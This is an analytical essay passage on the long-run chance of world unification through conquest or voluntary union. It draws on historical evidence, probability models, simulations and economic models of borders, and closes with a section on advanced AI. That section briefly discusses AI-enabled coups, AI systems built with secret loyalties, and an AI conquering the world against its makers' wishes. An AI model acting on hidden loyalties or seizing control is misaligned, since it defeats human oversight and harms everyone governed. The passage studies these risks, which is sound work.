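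How well balancing has worked depends a lot on which part of history one looks at. *The Foundations of Political Realism* notes that balance-of-power theory rests mostly on modern European history, an unrepresentative sample, and that some of its specific predictions do not match the evidence. On that point it cites, among other works, *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007), which applied the theory beyond Europe. A political scientist who reviewed four volumes on the subject similarly concludes in a Duck of Minerva blog post, *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive the arguments and evidence in those volumes, though a case remains for a weak version.

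Ancient China is the standard counterexample. Seven large states competed there for more than two centuries, and by 221 BC one of them, Qin, had conquered the other six. Rome did much the same to its rivals around the Mediterranean. *U.S. Hegemony* (Chase-Dunn and Zhai, 2025) finds that in most complex and hierarchical world-systems (sets of interacting societies), a single polity rose above the others, held its peak for a while and then declined.

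This evidence removes one reason to think that the hazard must be close to zero, since a coalition is not guaranteed to form in time. But most of the dominant powers in that pattern were hegemons whose rivals survived. The regular appearance of hegemons shows that the early stages of a world conquest are common. It is much weaker evidence about the last stage, when the remaining powers can foresee the conquest.

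### Offence, defence and nuclear weapons

An economic lead doesn't translate directly into the ability to conquer. North Korea has about one twentieth of South Korea's output, but Assadi thinks it has far more than one twentieth of the influence, because it has nuclear weapons and could bombard Seoul with massive artillery fire. He thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with only 5% of world output might have significant leverage over one with 95%. So even the 108-fold leap might not be enough for conquest.

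Nine states have nuclear weapons. If one of them tried to conquer the world, it would have to neutralise the other eight arsenals, either by destroying them before their owners could retaliate or by shooting down whatever they launched. If it had an 80% chance of neutralising each arsenal and the chances were independent, it would have about a 17% chance of neutralising all eight.

Nuclear arsenals would probably not fail independently, because one invention could defeat them all at once. Assadi's example is a technology that makes nuclear missiles easy to block. If a single nuclear power had it, that power might be able to conquer the world with its own nuclear weapons. If everyone had it, nuclear deterrence would disappear, and a country with superior conventional forces might conquer the rest. Having many separate arsenals gives little protection against this, just as extra hard drives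 in Eubanks's example gave no protection against an accident that destroys all of them.

Technology has shifted the advantage between attack and defence before. In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill mentions castles and trench warfare as innovations that favoured defenders until new offensive methods overcame them. Assadi gives the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean as an example of an unusually long defensive advantage. Farming societies displaced hunter-gatherers from arable land on the major continents, but the sea protected the islanders. That protection ended, through no action of their own, when people elsewhere improved navigation enough for ships to reach them.

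These examples suggest that a low hazard today may not stay low, but they all come from a period in which inventions kept arriving. Invention would stop at technological maturity, fixing the hazard at a level that depends on whether the final set of weapons favours attack or defence. An advantage for defence could produce the lasting balance of power that MacAskill envisages, while an advantage for attack would leave every surviving power permanently exposed. Assadi thinks it unclear which side will have the advantage.

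Research on past wars helps only a little with this question. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) notes that empirical work on whether offensive advantages cause war has lagged behind the theory. Scholars have used the First World War as both the main source of hypotheses and the main test of them. Ted Hopf made one of the few comparisons outside that war, between Europe in 1495–1521 and in 1521–59. The number of leading powers changed between the two periods, but war stayed about equally frequent, which Hopf explains by saying that the balance between attack and defence had not changed. This research concerns how often wars start, while the hazard of world conquest depends on how often wars end with one side absorbing the other. Offensive advantages could affect the two quite differently.

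### Two powers and a hundred units

A simple model shows that the prospects for world conquest depend heavily on whether each gain makes the next more likely. Two rivals share 100 units of power and start with 50 each. At every step one unit changes hands, and the contest ends when one side holds all 100.

If a fair coin decides each step, the contest lasts 2,500 steps on average. (For a fair coin, the average is the product of the distances to the two ends, here 50 × 50.)

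Now suppose that whichever side is ahead gains the next unit only 40% of the time, perhaps because its supply lines are longer or because neutral states help the weaker side. When the two are level, each has an even chance. Let e(d) be the average number of steps the leader needs to go from d units above 50 to d + 1 units above. From level, the first step always creates a leader, so e(0) = 1. After that the leader either gains a unit at once or, 60% of the time, loses one and has to win it back before trying again:

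e(d) = 1 + 0.6 × (e(d − 1) + e(d))

This simplifies to e(d) = 2.5 + 1.5 × e(d − 1). Apart from the small constant, each unit takes one and a half times as long as the one before. On average, the second unit takes 4 steps, the eleventh about 340, the fiftieth about 2.5 billion, and the whole contest about 7.7 billion.

| Leader's chance of gaining the next unit | Average steps until one side holds everything |
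|---|---|
| 60% | 238 |
| 50% | 2,500 |
| 49% | about 5,500 |
| 45% | about 1.1 million |
| 40% | about 7.7 billion |

The contest in every row is certain to end, as in any absorbing chain with finitely many states. Once the starting position no longer matters, the chance of conquest per step averages about 1 in 2,000 with a fair coin and about 1 in 7.7 billion when the leader gains 40% of the time. If a step takes a year, the 40% version gives only about a 12% chance of conquest over the billion years that the Earth will stay habitable. Both versions satisfy the fixed floor in premise 1, but the 40% version badly fails premise 3.

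The result depends heavily on how much each war transfers. If each war moved ten units instead of one, the leader would need only five net victories, and the 40% contest would end after about 54 wars on average. Slight resistance to the leader can therefore delay unification almost forever if power changes hands in small pieces, but it delays unification little if a single war can transfer a tenth of the world.

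The odds might also change during the contest. If an invention favoured whoever is stronger and moved the odds to 60%, three or four hundred steps would usually be enough to finish the contest from an even start. A world that spends nearly all its time at 40% could get most of its hazard from a few such episodes. These episodes are a form of step risk, and technological maturity might end them.

The model leaves out ways of staying divided as well as ways of unifying. It has no third parties, and its powers never break up or reach a stalemate. If defence became so strong that no territory changed hands, the hazard would be zero and neither power would ever absorb the other.

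### Simulations with many states

Researchers have simulated larger versions of this contest on computers, usually to study other questions. Cederman (2002), in *Endogenizing geopolitical boundaries with agent-based modeling*, argues that models with a fixed set of states make sense in stable times but do not capture periods such as the end of the Cold War, when states appear, disappear and change shape. In an agent-based model, the programmer gives each simulated state some rules of behaviour and lets the map develop from the states' interactions.

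In *Fortune Favours the Bold*, Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman (2011) simulated 50 states on a grid of 30 by 30 provinces to test whether overconfidence helps states in war. In each step, a state collects one unit of resources from each of its provinces and attacks the neighbour it has the best chance of beating, provided it thinks the chance is above 50%. The resources each side commits determine the odds, and the winner takes a province. A province becomes independent if it loses contact with its capital or the capital falls.

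The simulation was run 200 times, and each run stopped when only one state remained or when 50 steps had passed without fighting. Most runs ended with one state. Larger states collect more resources and so win more wars, as the 60% row of the table shows. Overconfident states did best because they attacked more often. Many of them overreached and were eliminated, but a few were lucky early on and grew too strong to stop.

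The simulated states cannot form defensive alliances, an omission that matters a great deal for the present question. Several states often attack the same weak neighbour without coordinating, because it is the best target for each of them, and the victim has to divide its resources between the fronts. Johnson and his co-authors acknowledge that defensive alliances could protect weak states, but members would need a way to coordinate and deal with free-riders. Real states sometimes manage this. The model also has no secession, apart from provinces that lose their capital. It shows that a world without balancing tends to end in one empire, but not that our world would.

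Kuperman (2010), in *A model for the emergence of geopolitical division*, started with 400 equal states on a square map and varied how the simulation decides wars. When he picked the winner at random, the number of states fell quickly until about ten were left, then much more slowly, and one country eventually held the whole map. He then gave each state a military power that rises with its area but falls steeply as its border lengthens, or as the border gets farther from the capital. The weaker side still has a chance in every fight. (With his randomness parameter set to 1, a state with twice its opponent's power wins about 82% of the time.)

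With these costs of overextension, states gain from expanding only up to a critical size. Several states then typically survive. Across 1,000 runs for each setting, their number held steady for at least 50,000 steps, ten times as long as it took to settle. Borders kept shifting, but the map stayed much the same. Doubling the cost parameter leaves about four times as many states if power depends on border length, and about 1.6 times as many in one version where power depends on distance from the capital.

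In the model, when distant territory is easy enough to hold, the critical size exceeds the whole map and one country takes everything. The Earth is also limited in size. Railways, aircraft and electronic communication have all made it easier to hold territory far from the capital, and if that continues, the size at which expansion stops being worthwhile could one day exceed the planet. The model doesn't imply that this will happen, since new weapons can also make distant borders harder to defend.

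Kuperman calls his stable maps metastable, which seems the right word. States in his model never split, and the weaker side always has some chance of winning, so by the reasoning about absorbing chains, an endless run should still end with one country. The 50,000 quiet steps would then correspond to the 7.7 billion in the two-power model, a delay so long that the certainty of eventual unification has no practical meaning.

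Models that allow large states to collapse tend to give different results. *Cycling in the Complexity of Early Societies* describes a model in which polities repeatedly grow and then quickly fall apart. Large polities last longer if the outcomes of conflicts depend mostly on wealth and power and if there is an accepted way to replace a dead ruler. In *A Life-Cycle Model of Human Social Groups Produces a U-Shaped Distribution*, groups that fuse into larger ones come to dominate within about 100 simulated years, mainly by outnumbering their opponents. Yet the larger groups diverge in size, and the resulting mix of very large and small groups persists for hundreds of years.

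Whether a simulated world ends in one empire therefore depends mainly on what the modeller assumes about size, alliances and collapse. Deciding which assumptions fit the real world requires comparing the models with history. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) does this for the old question of why China was so often a single empire while Europe remained divided. Jared Diamond had proposed that mountains and coastlines split Europe into defensible pieces. The paper's model simulates how states form on a detailed map of Eurasia's terrain and productive farmland.

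"The Fractured-Land Hypothesis" finds that terrain alone is enough to produce a unified China and a divided Europe in a model of state formation, but it isn't necessary. Differences in the quality of farmland, especially the large productive core in northern China, give the same result by themselves. So under the same rules of war, conquest tended to unite regions where rich land was concentrated or barriers were few, while elsewhere several states could survive for a very long time.

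This supports the idea that conquest has no universal hazard rate, since the frequency of conquest varied greatly between regions in the same centuries. The world looks more like Europe than like China, because the oceans are larger barriers than any in Europe and economic strength lies in several widely separated places. But modern transport has lowered the barriers. Atherton's *States at Dawn Part II* also lists factors that a model of the whole world would still have to include, among them military technology, disease, migration and attitudes towards statehood or religion.

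A simulation in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World* (2019) includes something close to the last of these. It divides Africa and Eurasia into squares 100 kilometres across. The squares carry "ultrasocial" traits, customs and institutions that help large groups cooperate, and the outcome of a war depends on these traits as well as on size. States can gain traits by occupying places that have them, and can lose them over time. This is one way to represent how a small but cohesive movement can beat larger and richer empires, as the early caliphate did.

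### Conquest since 1945

Between 1938 and 1940, Germany and the Soviet Union eliminated Austria, Czechoslovakia, Poland and the three Baltic states as independent countries. Since 1945 almost no recognised state has disappeared in this way. North Vietnam absorbed South Vietnam in 1975–76, but both governments had claimed to represent one country. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in 2022, but its attempt to take Kyiv failed.

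Attackers have also become more likely to lose. According to studies that Johnson and colleagues cite, states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, but a majority since 1945. This roughly matches the lower rows of the two-power table, although the side that starts a war is not always the stronger one.

If world conquest requires conquering one state after another, the record since 1945 suggests that the process has nearly stopped at the first step. The record is much weaker evidence about a sudden attempt by a power with a new weapon, because no such attempt has taken place. It also doesn't show why conquest became rare, because several possible causes appeared or grew stronger at about the same time: nuclear deterrence, American power, the spread of nationalism, the falling value of land compared with trade and skills, and a growing belief that conquest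 is illegitimate.

Whether conquest stays rare in the long run depends on why it is rare now. A missile shield could end nuclear deterrence, and American dominance may pass as earlier hegemonies did. National resistance might last longer, but an occupier with automated police and soldiers would need less cooperation from the people it ruled. Europe's great powers avoided a general war for 99 years after 1815, and before 1914 many people thought such wars were obsolete. There has been very little conquest for 81 years, which is good evidence that the risk is low now but weak evidence that it will be low in a thousand years.

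### Regional empires and a world with no outside

China, Rome and the caliphate are the best evidence that conquest can unite a large area, but each still had other powers outside its borders. A world conqueror would have none, which changes the problem in several ways.

Outside powers can prevent a unification. Napoleon and Hitler each controlled most of continental Europe, but Britain and Russia, on the edges of the continent, survived to lead the counterattack, and the United States joined them against Hitler. A contest for the whole world has no outside powers. If two blocs have absorbed everyone else, nobody remains to rescue the loser. Considering only this factor, the chance of unification should rise as the number of powers falls.

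Outsiders can also help to create an empire. *Tilly versus Milward*, a study of public support for European defence, contrasts two views of how a common threat affects a polity. In the view it associates with the sociologist Charles Tilly, external threats and wars create pressure to move power from the polity's parts to its centre. In the view it associates with the historian Alan Milward, the centre only strengthens capacities the member states already have. If Tilly is right, rulers of past empires could use the enemy beyond the frontier to hold a coalition together and justify taxes and armies. A ruler trying to conquer the whole world would lose this advantage once the last rival fell.

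Many past conquerors also came from the edge of the region they conquered, or from outside it. Qin lay on the western margin of the Chinese states, and Macedon on the northern margin of the Greek ones. The Mongols and the Manchus came from beyond China's settled heartland. Such powers could grow at a distance before their rivals took them seriously. Satellites and global trade statistics would make it hard for a power to grow unnoticed today, though a secret weapons programme or a new ideology might still go unnoticed.

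Regional outcomes also differ widely. In *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, Bennett recalls the historian Walter Scheidel's question of why no second Roman empire arose in Europe after 476, while vast Chinese empires kept recurring. The estimated chance of world unification in any given period would be substantial if based on China's reunifications, but very small if based on Europe's fifteen centuries without one. The world is a single case, and it is unclear which region it resembles more.

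Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that world government became feasible only recently, and this reply seems especially strong for conquest. Before the sixteenth century nobody could have sent an army to every inhabited continent, and before the telegraph a ruler might have waited months to learn of a revolt on the far side of the world. Until then, these limits kept the hazard of world conquest close to zero, but they no longer apply.

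If we assume that governing the whole world became feasible in 1866, with the first lasting telegraph cable across the Atlantic, the relevant record covers 160 years. That is too short to rule out even a 30% chance of conquest per century. Nuclear weapons, which make conquering the world so dangerous, have existed for about half of that time.

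## Whether voluntary union stays possible

Powers that cannot conquer one another could still agree to merge. If some small chance of such an agreement persisted in every century, premise 1 would hold even if nuclear weapons had made conquest hopeless.

### Reasons to merge and reasons to refuse

The main reason for independent powers to unite voluntarily is that they may be unable to solve some problems while they remain separate. Bostrom lists arms races, a scramble for space, and the danger that one state or small group gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. A singleton formed before anyone had such a lead could share the gains more evenly. This motive is strongest while nobody knows who will be ahead, because a power that is confident of winning has much less to gain from a merger.

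Bostrom also gives reasons to refuse union. If one state adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people that something better is possible. A world state that went wrong would have no neighbours to do any of this. According to an Independent Institute review of *The Size of Nations*, small states that trade freely also have to compete for citizens and capital, which gives their governments a reason to improve their laws.

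Catastrophes can make governments readier to accept these risks, as two world wars did within about thirty years. But the great powers gave up very little to the League of Nations or the United Nations, and neither body could overrule the strongest states. The United States Senate rejected membership of the League. The United States joined the United Nations in 1945, but it and four other powers each received a veto in the Security Council, and every member kept its own armed forces.

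Global institutions could also gain power gradually. Assadi notes that countries have arguably converged since the Cold War through official bodies, activist networks and shared policy debates, and that very different countries now have similar rules on human cloning. He also mentions Hanson's suggestion that national elites may merge into a global elite that in time acts as a kind of world government.

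These institutions lack force. Assadi's example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries obtain civilian nuclear power and withholds that help from any it finds to be pursuing nuclear weapons in breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that wants a bomb more than it wants reactors can accept that loss. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon three years later. Assadi thinks global bodies would become a world government if they could enforce their decisions directly, but states would first have to give them forces strong enough to defeat the states' own.

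A voluntary union also needs a great many states to agree. If each of 193 states independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agreed would be only 14%. Assadi finds it much easier to imagine a voluntary union of nearly all countries than of all of them, and he expects that force might also play some part. The consent of the great powers probably matters far more than unanimity.

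### An economic model of borders

Alesina and Spolaore (1997), in *On the Number and Size of Nations*, built the best-known economic model of why the world has many countries. Courts, a currency and a diplomatic service have large fixed costs, so they cost less per person in a bigger country. If nothing else mattered, one world government would be most efficient, as Spolaore (2012) points out in *The Economics of Political Borders*. But all the citizens of a country live under the same laws and policies, and a bigger population disagrees more about what these should be.

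In the model, people live evenly spaced along a line of length 1, and a person's place on the line stands for both location and political preferences. Each country covers one stretch of the line and has one government, which costs k however many people it serves. Its citizens pay equal taxes and vote on where to put the government, and the majority chooses the middle of the country. Someone at distance l from the government loses g × a × l in satisfaction, where g is the value of an ideally placed government and a measures how much distance matters.

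Creating or abolishing a country requires a majority in every country affected. The number of countries then settles at about

N = √(ga / 2k)

A planner maximising total satisfaction would choose √(ga / 4k) countries, about 30% fewer than voters end up with. If k is 1 and ga is 200, voters end up with 10 countries, while the planner would choose 7.

Suppose that k is 1, ga is 6 and a single world government sits in the middle of the line. Everyone pays 1 in tax. If voters were offered a split into two equal countries, taxes would double to 2, because half as many people would support each government. But everyone in the outermost quarter at either end would be a quarter of the line closer to their government, which is worth 6 × ¼ = 1.5 to them, more than the extra tax of 1. Together with the neighbours who would also gain overall, they make up 58% of voters, so the world state breaks up.

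The split makes people worse off on average. It cuts the average distance to the capital from a quarter of the line to an eighth, a gain of only 0.75 for an extra tax of 1, and those who lived beside the old capital lose 2.5 each. In this model, a world state is efficient as long as ga is at most 8k, but voters keep it only if ga is at most 4k, so they could vote to break up a world state that benefits humanity as a whole.

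In principle the centre could pay the outer regions to stay. Spolaore objects that a region has little reason to trust such an offer, because the centre can stop paying once leaving has become difficult. Outsiders can sometimes guarantee the promise. In 1971 Italy signed a treaty with Austria that would send disputes about Italy's German-speaking province of Bolzano to the International Court of Justice. A world state could not offer such a guarantee, because no foreign government would exist to sign the treaty.

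Fear of war makes union more attractive. Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, let p be the chance that a dealing between citizens of different countries turns into a conflict, and e the resources each person has at stake. Countries then have to arm, and the number of countries falls to about

N = √((ga − pe) / 2k)

A world state spends nothing on defence because it has nobody to fight. If pe is 3 in the example above, splitting the world adds 0.75 per person in defence costs to the extra tax of 1. The total of 1.75 is more than the 1.5 the outer quarters would gain, so the world state survives the vote. This fits Bostrom's view that a terrible war would increase support for a singleton. After some centuries without war, though, voters might no longer believe a split would bring war back.

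Taken literally, the model implies that voters reject a world state whenever ga − pe is above 4k and accept one whenever it is below. Union then has no steady chance of happening, and the hazard rate is the chance that conditions cross this threshold. They may be far from it. With no fear of war, a world of 193 countries corresponds to a ga of about 74,500k, while a world state needs a ga below 4k. The exact figure means little, because the model makes all countries the same size and war has done a great deal to shape real borders. But because the formula contains a square root, conditions have to change far more than the number of countries does.

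The results also depend on the assumption that people are evenly spaced. Radax (2009), in *The Number and Size of Nations Revisited*, tried other distributions and found that the even one is the exception. When more people cluster around the middle, for instance, the planner chooses fewer countries, so a world state would be closer if people's values converged. Radax also objects that the model is static, while real secessions take a long time and depend on what happened before.

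Everything so far assumes that voters decide. Rulers who can ignore their subjects' preferences favour larger countries, and Alesina and Spolaore conclude that democratisation leads to secessions. In Spolaore's example of three regions, one ruler of all three keeps more revenue than three separate rulers do together, because he pays the fixed cost of government only once. Dictators might therefore find a merger easier to agree on than voters would. But two of the three rulers would have to give up power and trust the third to keep paying them.

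### The growing number of states

In *Globalization and Political Structure*, the economists Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura count 125 sovereign states in 1820, 54 in 1914 and 76 in 1949. By Spolaore's figures, United Nations membership rose from 51 in 1946 to 193 by January 2012. According to E-International Relations' *The State of Secession in International Politics*, 131 states have formed since 1945, and 55 secessionist movements were active in 2011.

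States have also become smaller. David Lake and Angela O'Mahony studied the average territory of a state in *The Incredible Shrinking State* (2004). *Secession and the invisible hand of the international system* (2014) argues that they dated the peak in size too early because they left out colonies, most of which stayed under foreign rule well into the twentieth century. It dates the turning point to 1945 and argues that nuclear deterrence, a norm protecting existing borders, the end of multipolarity and a global economy changed the advantages and disadvantages of holding territory, so governments more often let regions leave peacefully.

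Trade gives small countries access to large markets. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg argue in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* that a country's borders determine the size of its market when trade is restricted, but under free trade even a small cultural or linguistic group can prosper as a separate state.

If these conditions were permanent, the hazard rate for voluntary union might have fallen for good, but they could easily reverse. In E-International Relations' *What’s Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, Alesina and Spolaore expect demand for independence to stay high only "as long as the world continues to be democratic, peaceful and open". Trade has not always favoured small states either. According to Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, the number of states fell by more than half between 1820 and 1914, during the first great wave of globalisation. The decades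 before 1914 were also the end of more than 500 years of consolidation in regions such as Europe and Southeast Asia. So about eighty years of fragmentation could well be temporary.

The number of states can also rise while power moves to a higher level of government. Alesina and Spolaore observe that Catalonia needs the Spanish government less if the European Union takes over many of that government's functions, so the EU makes regional secession more attractive. A world federation could likewise have a thousand small members.

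The United Nations, the most ambitious global institution yet created, has so far done more to fragment the world than to unite it. Its Charter strengthened the principle of self-determination, which gave stateless nations a legal argument for independence. This helped increase the number of governments that would have to consent to a world union.

### What a refusal does to the next attempt

A failed attempt at world union can make the next one less likely to succeed, because powers that value their independence can organise against it, for example by demanding vetoes or a right to leave. The European Union's treaties have included an explicit right to withdraw since 2009, and the United Kingdom used it to leave in 2020. Suppose the first serious attempt at world union has a 20% chance of success and each failure halves the chance of the next. Even with unlimited attempts, the world would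 have only about a 35% chance of ever uniting.

A failed attempt can also help the next one. Scottish nationalists lost their referendum on independence in 2014 and won 56 of Scotland's 59 seats in the British general election the following year. *The State of Secession in International Politics* concludes that even a lost referendum can strengthen a separatist movement, and the same could be true of a movement for union. The United States joined the United Nations a quarter of a century after refusing to join the League. But it joined with a veto, so the second attempt gained a crucial member by requiring less of it.

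States also have a lasting reason to refuse union, which Assadi calls a commitment problem. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could avoid the war by giving the first country 60% of whatever is in dispute. But that share would make it stronger, and the second country cannot be sure that it won't demand more later. A state that joins a permanent union and gives up its army faces an extreme version of this risk, because it has to trust every future government of the union.

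This creates a tension between premises 1 and 2. States will more readily join a union they can leave, but such a union isn't a singleton. They have the strongest reason not to join if they can never leave. A defender of the argument therefore cannot use the chance of the European Union gaining another member to estimate the chance of an irrevocable world union, because EU members can withdraw.

Supporters can reply that such a union has to be irrevocably accepted only once, however many times it has been refused. The vetoes and exit rights would also have to last, because if they lapsed after three centuries, they would only have postponed the union. Even a right to leave that remains in force may mean little once a member's army and industry have merged with everyone else's. Expecting these safeguards to last a million years means assuming that a divided world can preserve its institutions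 about as well as a singleton could.

This reply is a good answer to the idea that past refusals settle the matter, but it does not change the arithmetic of the 35% example. Union becomes nearly certain only if something keeps restoring its chances, such as new catastrophes or generations that have forgotten why their ancestors refused.

### Cooperation without a government

If states can solve their common problems by treaty, they have less reason to merge. Assadi draws here on the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had assumed that only a state could prevent overuse, either by managing the resource itself or by enforcing property rights. Ostrom found many communities that prevented it without a state. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into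 numbered spots, far enough apart that boats didn't interfere with one another. They drew lots for their starting positions and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the good spots over the year. They monitored one another and enforced the rules themselves.

The fishers, however, lived in a country with police and courts, and great powers have no such authority above them. The international campaign against CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, is a closer parallel because it succeeded without a world government. But giving up weapons may endanger a state's survival in a way that giving up CFCs did not.

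Arms control also requires inspections that both sides can trust. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest, held with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, in which contestants wrote software for verifying that a country was dismantling real warheads. The code had to appear sound to expert reviewers but still accept fakes. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material. Building on work by Jon Hovi and colleagues, Assadi also suggests that countries deposit large sums when they sign a treaty and lose the money if they break it. AI systems might one day enforce treaties too.

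Better ways of making binding promises would not clearly lower the chance of a singleton. They would make treaties work better and so reduce the need for a union, but they would also let a union make credible promises to regions that fear joining it.

Treaties might even produce a singleton, because the line between a strong confederation and a world government is blurred. States could build a worldwide confederation through a long series of agreements, none of which looked like a decision to unite the world, and vetoes against a formal merger might not stop them. Members might not know whether they could still leave until a powerful one tried. The American states adopted their constitution without settling that question, and settled it only in the Civil War, after eleven of them had tried to secede.

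## How advanced AI could change the chance of unification

Several writers on AI expect most of the chance of unification to fall in the few years or decades around the arrival of advanced AI. If they are right, that short period may matter more than the thousands of centuries after it.

In his Forethought essay on path-dependence, MacAskill bases this expectation on an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so progress keeps accelerating. He argues that even a small lead by one country or coalition could then soon become a decisive advantage. A power in that position would probably also try to stay there. *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly describes the transition as too unstable to last long. The post calls it implausible that several groups would each hold a decisive strategic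 advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves.

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) predicts that the superpowers will race for overwhelming superiority if no international body can prevent the development of dangerous AI. The chance of unification therefore depends partly on what governments do beforehand.

### What one dangerous decade adds

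Suppose the world has a 30% chance of unifying during one decade. That decade adds about 0.36 to the cumulative hazard, as much as about 36 centuries at a constant 1% chance per century. The yearly hazard during that decade is roughly 350 times as high as in an ordinary year.

The 30% is only an illustration, but it shows how much depends on what comes afterwards:

| Hazard rate after the decade | Unified after 10 more centuries | After 100 | Ever |
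|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1% per century, halving each century | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Constant 1% per century | 37% | 74% | 100% |

In the bottom row, unification is certain with or without the dangerous decade, which only shortens the average wait from 100 centuries to about 70. In the top row, unification can happen only during that decade. If the powers are still separate when it ends, perhaps because the final set of weapons favours defence, they stay separate.

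The argument from accumulated chances therefore adds little for anyone who expects AI to settle the matter quickly. Their probability of a singleton is roughly their probability that the transition produces one, and waiting a million years adds almost nothing. To be nearly certain of a singleton, they would have to expect either a transition that is very likely to unify the world or a series of transitions. Bostrom allows for a second transition in *Superintelligence*. Three transitions, each with a 30% chance of producing a singleton, would bring the total to about 66%.

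History is little help in estimating how high the chance of unification might peak, because no past century had machines that could do scientific research. The estimate has to come from the mechanisms by which advanced AI could change that chance.

### From a small lead to a large one

Whether an AI system gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage depends on how capable its rivals' AI is. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this with numbered levels of AI capability. Level 30 might be enough to dominate rivals at level 15 but be of little use against rivals at level 29. If so, no single invention is enough to win the race, and a leader has to get far ahead of its rivals.

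Accelerating growth could open a large gap in capability between two powers, even if the follower never falls further behind in time. Suppose two powers follow the same path, seven months apart. If their capabilities double every year, the leader is always about 1.5 times as capable as the follower. Now suppose each doubling takes half as long as the one before: twelve months, then six, then three. The leader is still about 1.5 times as capable after seven months, but more than five times as capable after 22.5 months, and nearly 19 times as capable about five weeks after that.

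*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that the best AI also produces the fastest improvements in AI. The leader's advantage then grows until it becomes decisive. But growth like this has to stop somewhere, since in the example infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. When the leader reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches the same ceiling seven months later, unless the leader has stopped it. The leader therefore has to use its advantage to gain control over its rivals before they catch up.

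The growth itself may not accelerate for long. To keep accelerating, each generation of AI has to speed up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. If each generation doubled the speed of research but the next took three times as much research to build, each step would take one and a half times as long as the last, and growth would slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat whether growth would keep accelerating as a key uncertainty. They cite Thorstad, who is sceptical and also doubts that existential risk is temporary, and a rejoinder by Kirk-Giannini and Davidson.

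The first country to automate AI research could outpace its rivals even without an intelligence explosion. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year.

The same reasoning can apply to a whole economy. Assadi notes that automation has not made human work worthless so far, because it creates new uses for labour and raises the relative value of tasks machines can't do. If machines could do everything, growth might depend only on investment, and growth would pay for more investment. In some conventional economic models, growth rates then rise enormously until the economy reaches physical limits. Economists are much more reluctant than futurists to say this is likely or near.

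### From a lead to control

A lead in AI research threatens other states' independence only if it produces a military advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two degrees of advantage that AI might provide. With the lesser, a state could subdue many adversaries, for instance with much better drones or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, but its rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from going further. With the greater, which they call a strategic monopoly, those weapons would no longer protect anybody. AI might create such a monopoly by locating nuclear submarines, finding every mobile missile launcher, or making missile defence work.

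World conquest probably requires the greater advantage, since a few surviving submarines could do the attacker unacceptable damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that AI will quickly bring military dominance. On this view, strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Robotics has progressed slowly compared with software, so a country with brilliant designs might still need years to build the factories, which is a serious problem if its window is seven months long.

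AI could also concentrate power within a state. Someone who wants to seize a government by force has always needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by Forethought, identifies three dangers that arise when machines can replace these people. A head of state could replace them with AI systems loyal to him personally. The developers of an AI system could give it secret loyalties, which would remain in place when the army or the civil service adopted it. Or a few people could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

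A coup of this kind would leave the world multipolar, because other states would still exist. It could indirectly raise or lower the chance of world unification. A dictator with automated forces could attack other countries without the consent of voters or conscripts. But the leading state might lose its lead because of an internal struggle for control.

Assadi mentions the possibility, which Bostrom discusses at length, that an AI system conquers the world against its makers' wishes. If nobody could challenge that system, it would be a singleton. This complicates one of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments. They point out that an intelligence explosion makes it harder for people to keep control of their AI systems, and conclude that it is less likely to give any nation a decisive advantage. That is a good reason for a nation not to race, but a much weaker reason to expect a multipolar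 world.

Finally, the prospect of advanced AI might persuade the powers to unite by agreement. The motive Bostrom describes, to share the gains before anyone knows who will win, would be strong in a race that everyone might lose. In one story in "Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity", the nuclear powers move all frontier AI development into one jointly inspected complex of data centres. The superintelligence they build there serves all their governments, whose wishes shape the rest of history. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a milder proposal, an international consortium modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, but say policymakers have shown less interest in it than in a national project.

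### What could keep the powers level

Catching up may be easier than leading. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and Werner's argument that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so the leader needs more and more of both for each advance. Followers can also train their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation). If these effects are strong, several powers will go through the transition close together. Assadi raises this possibility for any acceleration of growth.

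Followers can also steal an AI model by copying its weights, the numbers set in training that largely make up the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. In 2025 they reported that most people in the field placed AI companies at level two or three, and they thought a few months of quick fixes very unlikely to raise the companies to level four or five.

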